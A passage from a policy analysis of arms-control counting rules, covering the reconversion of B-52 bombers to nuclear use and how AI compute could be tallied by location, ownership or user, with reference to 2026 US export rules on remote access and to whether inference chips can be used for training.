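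Vaddi and Acton (2020), in *A ReSTART for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*, thought that Washington had acted in good faith over the submarines but would probably have raised the same objections in Moscow's place. They considered the bombers a less serious problem and proposed that Russia simply accept the converted B-52Hs. For the next generation of bombers, they suggested exempting conventional versions only if they were based separately from the nuclear ones. Satellites can monitor an aircraft's location much more easily than they can detect a switch inside it.

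They also saw that a state could get around the treaty without any nuclear wiring, by putting long-range ballistic or boost-glide missiles on bombers the treaty did not count. They named three such bomber types, including the Backfire, and proposed banning these missiles on them.

### What reconversion would take

Russia objected that the United States could reverse the conversions, and American officials have since confirmed that it could. In 2024 the Air Force estimated that restoring nuclear capability to about 30 B-52s would cost $4.5 million, or $150,000 an aircraft. Albon (2024), in *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*, reported that an official in the bomber's programme office called the work "relatively easy". Scappatura and Tanter report that Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot, described the original conversion as "a hedge against future uncertainty".

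In December 2024 President Biden signed a law that allowed the Air Force to reconvert the bombers once New START was no longer in force. The law called for work to begin within 30 days of the treaty's expiry and to finish by the end of 2029. Reconverting 30 aircraft in nearly four years, or about eight a year, seems slow for an easy job, but officials wanted to do the work during scheduled maintenance, which they usually plan two years ahead. The time needed to convert one aircraft is therefore a poor guide to how soon a whole fleet would be ready, though the Air Force could presumably change the schedule in an emergency.

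The restraint on the bombers weakened before New START expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, as the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) confirms. After it expired, Air Force Global Strike Command told TWZ it could make the whole B-52 fleet nuclear-capable if the president directed it to. Ryabkov, asked about that possibility before any decision, said Russia still had time to find the "most effective and least expensive response", according to TASS.

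Scappatura and Tanter argue that reconversion would substantially expand American nuclear capacity. Their own figures suggest a smaller effect in the near term:

| | Before reconversion | With 30 more nuclear B-52s |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-capable B-52s in the active fleet | 46 | 76 |
| Warheads under New START's counting rule | 46 | 76 |
| Nuclear cruise missiles they could carry | 920 | 1,520 |
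| Such missiles assigned to the B-52 force | about 500 | about 500 |

The 46 existing bombers could already carry every missile in the last row, with room for another 420. According to TWZ, this missile is the only nuclear weapon the B-52 is authorised to carry, though a replacement is in development. More bombers would let the Air Force spread the missiles out and lose fewer if an aircraft was shot down. But until the United States builds more missiles, the 30 extra aircraft would not increase the number of warheads the B-52 force could launch at once.

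## Commercial cloud data centres, at home and abroad

The US Air Force owns the B-52s it might convert back to nuclear use, but many AI chips belong to cloud providers, companies whose customers pay to run software on their machines over the internet. One data centre can serve both an American bank and a Chinese video app. Two states counting AI chips to establish parity would need a rule for whose total includes the chips in that data centre.

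### Who owns the chips and who uses them

According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing power, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It estimates that Google held the most, thanks to chips it designs itself. At least 71 percent of the total was therefore in private hands.

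Nvidia does not publish what each customer buys, but it has disclosed that its four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among the companies using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against the companies' capital spending. A mistake in the split between Microsoft and Meta would not change an American total. Gaps in coverage matter more for a comparison with China, because Epoch's dataset includes Huawei's chips but not those of smaller Chinese makers.

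Figures by country are older and rougher. In 2025 Konstantin Pilz and colleagues catalogued 500 AI supercomputers and placed about 75 percent of their combined performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. Companies owned about 80 percent of that performance, up from 40 percent in 2019. But the catalogue covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the performance of all AI supercomputers worldwide, and Chinese operators have had good reason not to disclose their hardware since the United States began restricting chip exports in 2022.

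Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. In September 2026, Epoch AI started a separate set of estimates for chip users, covering five frontier developers (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Epoch AI also thinks that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so a count meant to limit frontier training would include a great deal of other work.

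The difference matters most for China, whose companies cannot buy Nvidia's best chips and so rent them in other countries. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, puts the rented share at about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an October estimate of 24 percent from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. An analyst at the advisory firm Hutong Research, quoted in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, puts it at roughly 30 percent.

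ChinaTalk also puts the rented pool at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If that is a fifth of the total, Chinese firms use about 6 million, of which 4.8 million are in China. The last column below shows what each percentage would mean with that 4.8 million held fixed.

| Estimate | Date | Share rented abroad | Rented H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, earlier estimate | April 2026 | More than a third | More than 2.4 million |
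| Institute for Progress | October 2026 | 24 percent | 1.5 million |
| ChinaTalk, new model | November 2026 | About a fifth | 1.2 million |
| Hutong Research | November 2026 | About 30 percent | 2.1 million |

The two November estimates differ by about 900,000 H100-equivalents, more than data centres with probable Chinese tenants in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, added between January and October (about 700,000). ChinaTalk lowered its estimate over roughly the same months even though the sites were growing, presumably because of its new model. It calls its numbers "illustrative, not gospel". As with the Backfire's range, analysts can agree on what they are measuring and still produce very different estimates.

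The rented chips matter more for frontier training, because they are in much larger clusters than most Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk estimates that the rented chips make up a third of the compute Chinese firms can use to train the most advanced models. That implies a total of about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, with 2.4 million of them in China. Counting compute by user rather than location would therefore raise China's frontier total by half.

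### What a government can demand from a cloud company

The argument for counting private data centres is that the military already has contracts with their owners. In December 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. These companies are four of the five largest owners of AI compute. Amazon runs separate data centres for classified government work, which a rival could reasonably want counted in full. But the armed forces could also buy more time on the companies' ordinary machines, without any change to the hardware.

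A government can also compel companies to serve it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 has let American presidents put defence orders ahead of a company's other business and allocate materials, services and facilities. The original act also let the government requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953.

In October 2023 President Biden used the act to require something close to a compute declaration. His executive order made companies report any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s at training precision, along with its location and total computing power. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The United States therefore had at least the legal framework for counting its largest private clusters for a little over a year, though only for its own use.

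The Pentagon raised the act again in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke it unless Anthropic dropped its limits on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the company challenged in court. The administration did not invoke the act.

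This is some evidence that officials think they can direct an AI company by law. It is weaker evidence about data centres, because Hegseth wanted different terms for using a model, not a share of anyone's chips. Anthropic also rents much of its compute from companies such as Amazon and Google, so a legal order for computing power would probably have gone to them.

China has broader powers on paper. Its National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian resources once it orders a mobilisation, and obliges companies to comply. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support intelligence work in peacetime too. State-owned telephone companies run some of the country's largest clouds, and officials can instruct them directly.

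If a power to requisition were enough for an item to count, though, almost everything inside a state's borders would count. Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, set up in 1951, US airlines commit aircraft to military transport in an emergency, but SALT II did not count airliners. The case for counting chips is stronger, because an airliner makes a poor bomber without months of rebuilding, while a rented chip needs only new software and perhaps a faster network.

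### Laws, contracts and foreign customers

American law makes seizure harder than a rival might assume. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their private property. A president who wanted Microsoft's data centres for a secret training run would need a statute, a budget and the cooperation of engineers who know how to run them.

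China's companies have much less protection of this kind. If the two states gave private compute a lower weight where courts protect its owners, American data centres would count for less than identical Chinese ones. Beijing could fairly object to giving up more chips because its rival has stronger courts. Although legal limits are a good reason to doubt that Washington would seize a data centre on short notice, they are a poor basis for weighting compute in an equal treaty.

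Commercial contracts give both governments a more practical reason not to take over a cloud provider's machines. The provider has sold much of its capacity in advance, and its customers include hospitals, banks and the government's own suppliers. A state that took the machines from these customers would therefore hurt itself. This restraint is strong in an ordinary crisis but would presumably weaken in a major war, when governments accept far greater harm.

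One compromise would count only what a government could use without breaking other people's contracts. If a provider had 1 million H100-equivalents, with 50,000 rented by the armed forces and another 100,000 idle, this rule would count 150,000. Counting only present military use would give 50,000, and counting everything the government could requisition would give the full million. The compromise has some logic, but idle capacity changes by the hour, and a provider can create more by cancelling a lease.

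Foreign customers are another reason not to count all of a provider's chips toward its home state. If a tenth of the five big American companies' chips were abroad, counting by location would lower the American share of the world's AI compute by about 7 percentage points, and clients in Europe or Asia would be using some of the chips still in the United States. A German manufacturer that rents an American cluster is not adding to American military power in any ordinary sense, but the provider could still end the contract and give the chips to someone else.

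### Where it stands, who owns it, who uses it

A test based on location is the easiest to check, because a large data centre needs a substation, cooling equipment and often its own power plant, all of which analysts can see from above. But a state limited at home could rent computing power abroad, much as German aircraft companies moved work to Sweden and Italy after Versailles. On ChinaTalk's figures, a location test would already leave out 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

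An ownership test would close part of that gap, since company accounts and share registers usually identify a parent company. But a data centre can have several owners. One company may own the land and building, another the chips, and a lender may have a claim on both. Firms can also reincorporate elsewhere. An investor may control a company without owning most of it, so a rule based on headquarters would also need a rule about control.

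Counting chips by user comes closest to measuring what a rival fears in peacetime, which is the models the other side is training, but it is also the least stable of the three methods. In early November 2026, after US officials expressed concern, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent, the Chinese internet company, according to ChinaTalk. The lease would have made those chips Chinese by use for five years, although their ownership would have stayed American. If an American developer took over the lease instead, the gap between the two states' totals would shift by 200,000, even though the chips stayed where they were.

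"User" is ambiguous too. When Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, the user could be Microsoft, OpenAI or the customer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out that a developer may have no operational control over such chips and so be unable to switch them to research. How Epoch treats these arrangements could change its estimate of a developer's compute by around 10 to 25 percent. For a parity count, it makes sense to define the user as whoever decides what the chips calculate.

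The tests also address different concerns. In a crisis, a Chinese firm that rents chips from an American company could lose access within minutes, because the owner controls the accounts. The host government could also cut the power. Rented chips are therefore a poor reserve for a state that expects a conflict with the owner or the host government, and a count of wartime capacity might reasonably leave them out of the renting state's total.

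A tenant that had already trained a model and copied it home would keep it even if Washington then cancelled the lease. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which the tenant could copy in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. A count meant to equalise what each side can train in peacetime would therefore have to include rented chips for as long as the tenant rents them.

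### A Chinese tenant in Malaysia

These tests conflict most often in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. By ChinaTalk's count, three data centres there hold about 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. The operator DayOne runs the two largest. Bridge Data Centres, backed by the American investment firm Bain Capital, owns the third.

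Renting out a data centre can involve more parties than a landlord and a tenant. According to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026), Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provides Chinese firms with computing power from chips in South-East Asian data centres, including some in Malaysia. It has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and at one point planned to rent 68.4 megawatts from Bridge, enough for nearly 50,000 H100s at about 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling. American authorities suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips into China and have confirmed a criminal investigation.

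In a simplified case with the same structure, a data centre in Johor holds 100,000 H100s, which a Singapore company bought from Nvidia. An American fund controls the firm that owns the building. A Chinese company rents 60,000 of the chips, an American company rents 10,000, and customers from Malaysia and elsewhere rent the remaining 30,000.

| Counting rule | Added to China's total | Added to the US total |
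|---|---|---|
| Where the data centre stands | 0 | 0 |
| Who owns the building | 0 | 100,000 |
| Who owns the chips | 0 | 0 |
| Who uses most of the chips | 100,000 | 0 |
| Each user's own share | 60,000 | 10,000 |

Depending on the counting rule, the same data centre can put either state 100,000 ahead or leave the balance unchanged. Two of the rules exclude it because neither Malaysia nor Singapore is a party. Excluding it would favour whichever state had more compute in third countries, and would give each state a reason to put its next data centre there. Forward-based systems raised a similar question in the SALT talks, but the US government owned those systems.

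The last two rules in the table give different results when a tenant's share falls just below half. If the Chinese tenant gave up 11,000 chips, it would be left with 49 percent of them, and the "most of the chips" rule would remove all 100,000 from China's total. The rule that counts each user's share would remove only the 11,000. This proportional rule is harder to cheat and fairer to the other customers, but inspectors would need every customer's contract to apply it.

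### How the 2026 export rules divide up the same chips

American officials have had to decide similar cases for their export controls, and by the end of 2026 they were using location, headquarters and use together. Before November, exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to a company anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains. Officials added rules about users more gradually. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned exporters that supplying data centres that train models for Chinese-headquartered firms was a "red flag" for military or weapons use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

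In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, loosened one restriction and asked for more information in return. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China, such as Nvidia's H200. The chips must have a "total processing performance", or TPP, below 21,000. TPP is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 or H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

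The rule also caps memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can move data to and from its memory, at just under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The officials who wrote the rule evidently thought that computing speed, the only thing H100-equivalents measure, was too crude a guide to what a chip could do.

To qualify for the easier review, an exporter must list any intended remote users who are in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of them. It must also certify that the chips are not for military use. If the buyer rents out the chips, neither the buyer nor its customers may transfer model weights (the trained parameters) to anyone the exporter has not disclosed, unless the bureau agrees. The application therefore covers the chip's location, its user, the user's parent company and the resulting model.

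It also sets a fixed ratio for each chip model, under which total exports to China and Macau may not exceed half the computing power that the maker has shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had shipped 1 million H200s for use in the United States, at most 500,000 could go to China. This resembles the tonnage ratios of the Washington Naval Treaty, but it covers only American-designed chips under licence. The Huawei chips China buys and the newer Nvidia chips its firms rent abroad do not count toward the limit.

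The January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered firms outside China, so ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had a better chance of a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Johor. According to ChinaTalk, a House of Representatives disclosure on 19 November showed that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that the bureau had returned every application without action. Approval would have nearly doubled the pool of chips that Chinese firms use abroad.

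In November the bureau addressed rented capacity with an interim final rule that took effect on the 19th. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad if it knows that the centre gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million TPP of remote access. At 15,800 TPP each, that is about 760 H100s. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the threshold at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which is consistent with 760 H100s if each of those chips is a little over twice as fast as an H100. In the Johor case above, the Chinese tenant's 60,000 H100s are 79 times the threshold.

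Much of the rule's detail is there to stop people splitting or relabelling their use:

- Separate sites that work as one pool count together as "linked data centers".
- Access through a middleman counts. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes a passage that extends this to a non-Chinese customer who trains models for a Chinese company.
- If a data centre can't or won't give enough information about its customers, the bureau presumes that the exporter knows of the restricted use.
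- Chips already installed can come under the rule later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre needs authorisation if it starts using them for restricted customers.

Existing providers that want to keep serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The bureau also stated that an older control on exports "for" a Chinese company had always covered a data centre where that company was the main remote user, with more than half of the total compute. This is the all-or-nothing rule in the Johor table, which the bureau combines with a threshold on the tenant's own share.

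The location and headquarters tests still apply alongside the new one. Exporters now need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any use, unless the recipient's ultimate parent is American and the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, where only pre-approved organisations are exempt. A Microsoft data centre in Johor is exempt from the Malaysian restriction because its owner is American, but it would still need a licence if it rented more than 760 H100s' worth of compute to Tencent.

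The rule also has a purpose test, which exempts compute that a data centre provides only for "commercial recommender systems". These rank or suggest products and content but do not generate anything new. DayOne gets 69 percent of its revenue from one company, which it describes only as having a leading short-form video platform. ChinaTalk takes this company to be ByteDance. If ByteDance could describe most of its Johor capacity as running recommendations, the exemption might cover much of the overseas compute that the rule was written to restrict. Chris McGuire warned on ChinaTalk's podcast that a broad reading would open a very large loophole.

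The rule also does not currently cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese firm can rent computing power in Virginia that it may not rent in Johor. ChinaTalk expects the bureau to clarify this. American officials can at least inspect data centres in Virginia and shut off their tenants.

It is also uncertain whether the bureau has the authority to regulate rented computing. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had earlier advised that providing computational capacity was a service outside its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The bureau had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it this authority. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. A court could decide that the bureau has been regulating users without authority.

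Whatever its legal basis, the rule has already had some effect. Tencent's president said that reduced access to computing power could delay a future generation of its Hunyuan model, and bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, according to The Straits Times. ChinaTalk estimates that each tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops would delay the growth of the country's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028, and that stopping half would delay it by five or six months. The estimate covers compute, not model quality, and depends heavily on enforcement, which ChinaTalk doubts after Trump pressed for the return of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

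### Why an export rule is not a parity count

These rules show that a government can write working definitions of location, headquarters and use, and can demand customer lists from data centres abroad. But the US government wrote the rules, interprets them and can grant exceptions, and it accepted no limit on its own compute in return, so they are not evidence that two rivals could agree on any of this.

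China has rejected the US restrictions. A foreign ministry spokesman called the November rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). But China has been careful in practice, and a week later it extended a pause on its own export curbs for several critical minerals (Hindustan Times, *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*). Each government is treating the other's supplies as something to bargain over, which is very different from declaring its own holdings.

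Using the tests from an export rule in a mutual count would also count some chips twice. Washington's tests can overlap because any one of them is enough to require a licence. If both states copied that approach, each total would include every chip that the state's companies owned or used. The 100,000 chips that Oracle planned to lease to Tencent would then count towards the US total because Oracle owned them, and towards the Chinese total because Tencent used them. The difference between the two totals would be the same as if neither state had counted the chips, but each state would have room for 100,000 fewer other chips under its ceiling.

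A mutual count would need one test, or an order of priority among several, and the United States would have to accept the result too. If the test were who uses the chips, American inspectors would want to know which Chinese companies rent them in Johor, and Chinese inspectors would want to know who rents them in Virginia. The January rule already requires exporters to give Washington the names of remote Chinese users, but no American cloud provider has to give Beijing similar information.

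## Chips that serve consumers

The export rule of November 2026 exempts computing power that data centres provide only for recommending videos or products. In talks on a parity count, either state might ask for the same treatment for chips that run chatbots, because these run finished models rather than train new ones. That exemption would be safe if the chips were hard to use for training and if models in use posed no threat to a rival, but both conditions seem less plausible now than they did a few years ago.

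### What training demands of the hardware

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The cluster repeats the same step many thousands of times:

1. Groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and take a different batch of text.
2. Each group runs its text through the model and compares the predictions with the real next tokens.
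3. It then works backwards through the calculation to find how each parameter should change to reduce the error.
4. The groups send each other these proposed changes and average them.
5. Every group applies the average, which makes the copies identical again, and the next step begins.

During training, the predictions take about two calculations per parameter for each token, and the backward pass takes about four. A chip handles thousands of tokens together, so it uses each parameter many times each time it reads it from memory, and computing speed is usually the limit. Training also needs more memory than serving, because the chips have to store the proposed changes and running averages of earlier ones. A common setup takes about 16 bytes per parameter. For a trillion parameters, that is 16 terabytes, the full memory of 200 H100s.

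The chips depend on one another because they must exchange changes to the model. For a trillion-parameter model, the changes take up as much space as the model itself, so sending them over a 10-gigabit link would again take about 27 minutes, while the calculation between exchanges might last only 20 seconds. To finish the exchange in another 20 seconds, a group would need 800 gigabits a second. Training clusters therefore have very fast networks, and one slow or broken chip can hold up all the others.

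### What serving demands

Serving has two phases, which *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) calls prefill and decode. In prefill, the chips read the prompt and produce the first token. They can process all the prompt's tokens together, so this phase also favours computing speed. In decode, the model adds one token at a time, and each depends on the ones before it.

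Decoding puts much more strain on memory. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 60 of an H100's 80 gigabytes. To generate one token for one user, the chip must fetch all 60 gigabytes, which takes about 18 milliseconds at its 3.35 terabytes a second. The calculation takes about 0.06 milliseconds, so the chip would spend more than 99 percent of its time waiting for memory. Operators reduce this waiting by generating tokens for many users at once, since one fetch then serves all of them, but each conversation takes up additional memory.

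The answers need very little network capacity. At about 4 bytes a token, a data centre that generates 10 million tokens a second sends out 0.32 gigabits of text a second. Chips that share one large model need fast links to each other, but two groups of chips that serve separate copies hardly need to communicate.

### Clusters that can do both jobs

The Chinese developer DeepSeek served its models on chips that could also train models. It trained V3 and R1 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, according to *How DeepSeek Did It*, and then served both models on the same type of chip. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Zhidongxi (2025) reported that the service cost $87,072 to run for one day in late February 2025. At $2 per chip per hour, that would rent about 1,800 H800s, nearly as many as the training cluster had. DeepSeek also spread each model across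 many servers, so the serving chips presumably had a fast network.

DeepSeek wrote, in a system overview that Atlas Cloud reprinted, that all its servers handled user requests at the daytime peak and that it moved some of them to research and training at night. An inspector who arrived at midday might have found every chip serving users, including some that would be used for research or training that night.

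A fleet of 1,800 chips is too small for a frontier training run today. Even in 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* put the largest companies' training clusters at tens or even hundreds of thousands of chips. But a company that serves hundreds of millions of people probably needs a fleet that large too. If the fleet has the same chips and network as a training cluster, the company can convert it to training mostly by loading different software.

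Some chipmakers now make separate chips for the two jobs. In April 2026 Google announced two versions of its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference, according to Quartz (2026). Up to 9,600 of the training chips can work as one unit, according to Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs*. The inference chips come in units of up to 1,152 and have more memory bandwidth than the training chips.

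Vahdat also writes that both chips "can run various workloads", so the TPU 8i can still train models, though less efficiently. Under a rule like SALT II's, Google would have to show a functionally related observable difference, and a chip that can do the job the rule limits doesn't have one. Product names don't reliably show a chip's purpose either. Google has since added a TPU 8tx, whose name resembles the training chip's, but Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* markets it for secure and confidential inference.

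Newer models may also narrow the difference between the networks. Many are "mixture of experts" models, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. These can sit on different chips, so serving such a model creates a lot of traffic between them. ServeTheHome, reporting on Google's presentation at the Hot Chips 2026 conference, noted that faster calculation alone is therefore no longer enough. Google doubled the bandwidth between its inference chips, an improvement that training would also need.

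A network limit could rule out most training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to the outside, which could carry tokens but not training updates. A group of 128 H100s would have about 10 terabytes of memory, too little for the 16 terabytes in the trillion-parameter example, but it could still train a smaller model. Scher and Thiergart also want developers to start work early on chips that can only do inference. The TPU 8i is not limited to inference.

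### Training spread over several sites

Slow links between data centres once made it impractical to combine many serving sites for a single training run. A method called DiLoCo reduces the problem by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps, then send only the total change in its parameters. The sites combine these changes and resume training. If they exchange changes every 24 steps instead of every step, total traffic falls by a factor of 24.

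Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, changed the method so that no site has to wait for the others. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that this reduced the bandwidth needed in a simulation with eight data centres from 198 gigabits a second to 0.84. Google also used the new method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In tests of quality, models trained this way averaged 64.1 percent, compared with 64.4 percent for conventional training.

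These were small models by frontier standards. The paper's largest run by computation trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × (5 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 3 × 10^22 calculations. Ten thousand H100s could do that in under an hour at full theoretical speed.

Bandwidth might not prevent a much larger run. If traffic grew in proportion to the parameters, a trillion-parameter model would need 83 times as much bandwidth as the 12-billion-parameter one, or roughly 170 to 420 gigabits a second. That is probably an overestimate, since a bigger model usually takes longer to complete each step. A large cloud company could probably pay for such links between its main data centres, but a chain of small serving sites might not have them.

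Quality at that scale is harder to predict. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) argues that the method reduces communication but combines the sites' changes less well. It also cites earlier work in which DiLoCo matched or beat conventional training with the same amount of computing. A state hiding a banned run might accept some loss of quality. Scher and Thiergart expected that such a state would use highly distributed training, and that sites with only about 5,000 chips could contribute.

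The method also suits chips that are free only part of the time. Douillard and colleagues simulated a day-night cycle in which a run on four groups of chips could periodically borrow twelve more. If the run did half its calculations at normal speed and half at four times that speed, it would ideally finish in 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 of the usual time. They reported 0.62, so the figure presumably leaves out most practical delays. Conventional training with the same borrowed chips took 0.80 of the usual time. In another experiment, they combined two generations of Google chips in a single run, so the chips in a serving fleet wouldn't all need to be the same generation.

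### Reinforcement learning is mostly inference

Developers use reinforcement learning (RL) after pre-training to make a model better at tasks such as mathematics and programming. The model makes several attempts at each task, and a program or another model grades them. The chips then update the parameters to make the better attempts more likely, and the new version of the model makes the next set. With 256 tasks and eight attempts at each, the model makes 2,048 attempts before each update.

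Writing the attempts, known as rollout, is inference. Rollout uses the same software as a deployed chatbot, according to *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026). *SortedRL* (2026) identifies memory bandwidth as the main limit on rollout speed, as it is in most serving.

Several teams have measured how much of RL goes to rollout. *EfficientRollout* (2026) gives figures for a 7-billion-parameter model, *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) for two Cantonese-language models, and *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) for models that work through tasks over many turns. "B" in the table stands for billion parameters.

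| Reported by | Workload | Share spent on rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Gholipour and colleagues | Own test, ordinary answers | 49 percent |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Own test, long reasoning | 58 percent |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Earlier studies they collected | about 70, 85 and over 90 percent |
| *EfficientRollout* | 7B model | 58.0–71.4 percent, mean 64.3 |
| Gao and colleagues | 8B and 32B models, many-turn tasks | over 70 percent |
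| *SortedRL* | Answers of up to 16,000 tokens | up to 70 percent of computing resources |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | First stage, 8B and 30B models | 37 and 23 percent |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | Second stage, long reasoning, 8B and 30B models | 80.8 and 86.6 percent |

The length of the answers explains much of the spread. In the first stage of the Cantonese project, the larger model spent 41 percent of the time on updates and 23 percent on writing answers. Once its reasoning grew longer, writing took nearly seven-eighths of the time. Frontier reasoning models also write long answers, which suggests that their share of time spent writing is towards the high end, but these measurements all come from much smaller models.

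Most of these figures are shares of time. They overstate rollout's share of the calculations because many chips sit idle while the last few answers finish. In one run in *EfficientRollout*, 99 percent of the answers were done within 30 seconds, but the last took about 123. Time is still the more useful measure for counting chips, since the owner must keep the idle chips available.

Suppose a state uses 100,000 chips for an RL run, with 80,000 chips generating attempts and 20,000 updating the model. With an exemption for inference, only the 20,000 would count, although the run would stop without the other 80,000. The exemption would also become more valuable as developers moved more training to RL. In the Cantonese project, the main RL stage took 1,697 chip-hours, while all the project's earlier training took 327, not counting the pre-training another developer had done on the models it started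 from.

An outsider might be able to distinguish rollout from consumer service because the chips used for rollout regularly receive new parameters, whereas a chatbot may run on the same ones for weeks. But the transfers can be small. Gao and colleagues found that more than 95 percent of the parameters don't change in a typical RL update, and by sending only the changes they could update distant chips within 20 seconds over a 20-gigabit link. A serving site with a network too slow for pre-training could therefore do most of the work in RL.

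The table roughly classifies serving clusters based on this evidence. It assumes a frontier model too large for a few servers.

| Serving cluster | Pre-training | Rollout for RL |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of general-purpose AI chips on one fast network | Yes, mainly with new software | Yes |
| The same chips with slow links between servers | Poorly without a new network | Yes |
| A large cluster of TPU 8i inference chips | Probably, but less efficiently | Yes |
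| Many small sites with good links between them | Perhaps, with methods not yet proven at frontier scale | Yes |
| Isolated groups of 128 chips with links too slow for training updates | No | Barely, because new parameters arrive too slowly |

### Borrowing chips without turning users away

A company may even be able to serve its users and train a model at the same time, because it must buy enough chips for the busiest moments and some are underused the rest of the time. When Gao and colleagues replayed a day of real requests on eight H800s running an 8-billion-parameter model, the chips used an average of 18.9 percent of their computing capacity and 14.3 percent of their memory bandwidth or capacity, depending on how the measure treats the chip's main memory.

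 That was one replay with a small model, so it is weak evidence about commercial fleets in general.

Their system, ROSE, keeps the chatbot's model and the model in training on the same chips and gives users priority. With 16 to 48 chips for training and 16 to 64 borrowed from serving, training ran 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as on a fixed set of chips, and the service still met its response-time targets. *ModelLess* (2026) points out that when models are larger, keeping a second one on a chip takes up memory that the first needs for users' conversations. *ModelLess* hands over whole chips instead, which takes seconds. It doesn't compare its overall results with ROSE's.

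### What running models can do

The case for an exemption has so far depended on whether serving chips could train models, but a state can also benefit from a finished model without further training if it can run enough copies. The data centre that generates 10 million tokens a second could instead run 200,000 agents at 50 tokens a second each. An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor. Moving a chip from chatbot users to agents requires no new hardware, and often no new model.

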